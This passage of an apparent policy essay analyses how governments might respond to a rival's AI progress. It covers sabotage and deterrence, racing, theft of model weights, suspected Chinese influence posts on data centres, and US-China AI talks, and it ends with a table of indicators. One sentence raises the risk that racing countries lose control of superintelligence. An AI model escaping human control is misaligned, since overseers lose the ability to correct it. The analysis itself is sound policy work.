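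With all these additions, the scenario looks much more like the international agreement that Barnett and Scher favour than like a standoff, and they hope countries would move from the standoff to the agreement. They rate the risk of war as high in the sabotage scenario and in the American project, medium under light regulation and low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are the judgments of two people who openly want a halt, and they call thinking about the sabotage scenario "nascent".

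Sabotage can discourage a country from seeking dominance, but it doesn't make AI safe. Even in a stable standoff, two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

### Racing and stealing

A government that cannot stop its rival may try to develop AI faster instead. In a mathematical model from RAND, governments weigh the benefits of being first against dangers such as losing control of the AI or starting a war. The results suggest that governments will continue to have reasons to accelerate, though the model leaves out much of what happens in a real race.

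Stealing the work may be even more attractive. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, and thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A trained model is a set of computer files, so a thief can copy it without damaging the original or killing anyone. One reader who defended MAIM argued that theft is itself a kind of attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

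Lawfare argues that in arms races, weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them, and that digital technology is easier to copy. If AI follows this pattern, being first brings only a short advantage, and a government has little reason to risk a war over it.

But copying works best while progress is fairly slow. Today, a stolen model that is three months old is nearly as good as the developer's newest one. In a takeoff that fits ten years of progress into one, it would be as far behind as a model two and a half years old is now. The thief would also need enough chips to run it. So theft gives governments an alternative to violence for now, but it may stop being one when they are most tempted to attack.

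### Posts about electricity bills

A foreign government could also try to slow American AI by encouraging Americans to oppose it. On 28 August 2026, the social media platform X said it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. According to Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?*, about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in ways that X thought could manipulate the debate. They claimed data centres strained the electricity grid and raised prices, and some shared cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

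Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reports the claim under a headline that goes well beyond the evidence. The 200 accounts were one in a thousand of those X had found. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that X described the accounts as suspected Chinese accounts, which does not show that the Chinese government ran them. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI company that needs data centres, so he has an interest in discrediting people who oppose them.

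OpenAI had made a similar claim in June. It said it had disrupted two covert networks linked to China that used ChatGPT to write posts about AI's energy use and about tariffs, but that neither had gained much attention. OpenAI has the same interest as X, but two companies reporting similar activity makes it more likely that someone in China was trying to influence the debate.

Americans had many reasons of their own to object to new data centres. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, 61% opposed them in their area, up 12 percentage points from the previous survey. In a YouGov poll, 24% thought new data centres were good for the country and 47% thought they were bad.

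The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, strongly supported data centres at first. In August he said that his administration had halted some 1,800 AI data centre projects, according to Global Times' *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data‑center debate* (2026). He denied that this had anything to do with China and said he had listened to Texans. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has a strong interest in repeating his denial, but Abbott is a Republican with no obvious reason to protect China.

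No attack on AI has held up close to 1,800 projects. If a foreign government could influence decisions like Abbott's even slightly, it would achieve more than most saboteurs, at almost no risk of war. There is no good evidence that any government has succeeded in this, but trying costs so little money that it is worthwhile even if it nearly always fails.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

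Of the alternatives to force, only agreement could remove the reason to attack. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were to hold their next exchange by November.

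The incident channel could help prevent mistaken attacks. A government that noticed something alarming could ask about it before acting, and its rival could explain that an accident was not an attack. But the government would need inspections to verify that explanation.

A larger bargain would also face opposition in the United States, where Wildeford and Delaney expect critics to portray any deal made under a Chinese threat as weakness or a surrender to blackmail. Starting talks before anyone has made a threat avoids part of this problem. It also gives the two governments a chance to agree on what they most fear while neither believes the other is about to win.

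### What would change the estimate

On present evidence, a nuclear-armed state worried about a rival's AI is much more likely to spy, steal and interfere secretly than to attack openly. Several developments would make open force more or less likely:

| Observation | Chance of open force | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's AIs visibly do almost all of its AI research, and its lead is growing | Higher | Waiting becomes more dangerous |
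| Theft and spying stop working | Higher | The weaker side loses its peaceful ways to keep up |
| A government says which AI work it would answer with force, and the rival carries on | Higher | Backing down would make later threats less believable |
| Fighting starts over Taiwan | Higher | The two sides have less peace left to lose |
| The lead stays at a few months and copies spread quickly | Lower | Losing the race costs little |
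| The incident channel settles a real alarm | Lower | Each side has a reason to ask before it acts |
| Inspectors gain access to the largest projects | Lower | Governments have less need to guess |

Better protection for data centres could make an attack either less or more likely. Once the protection is in place, an attack achieves less, so a rival has less reason to try one. But while it is still being built, the rival may decide that it has to attack now or lose the chance. Israel and the United States had a similar reason to hurry in 2025, before Iran could rebuild its ruined air defences.
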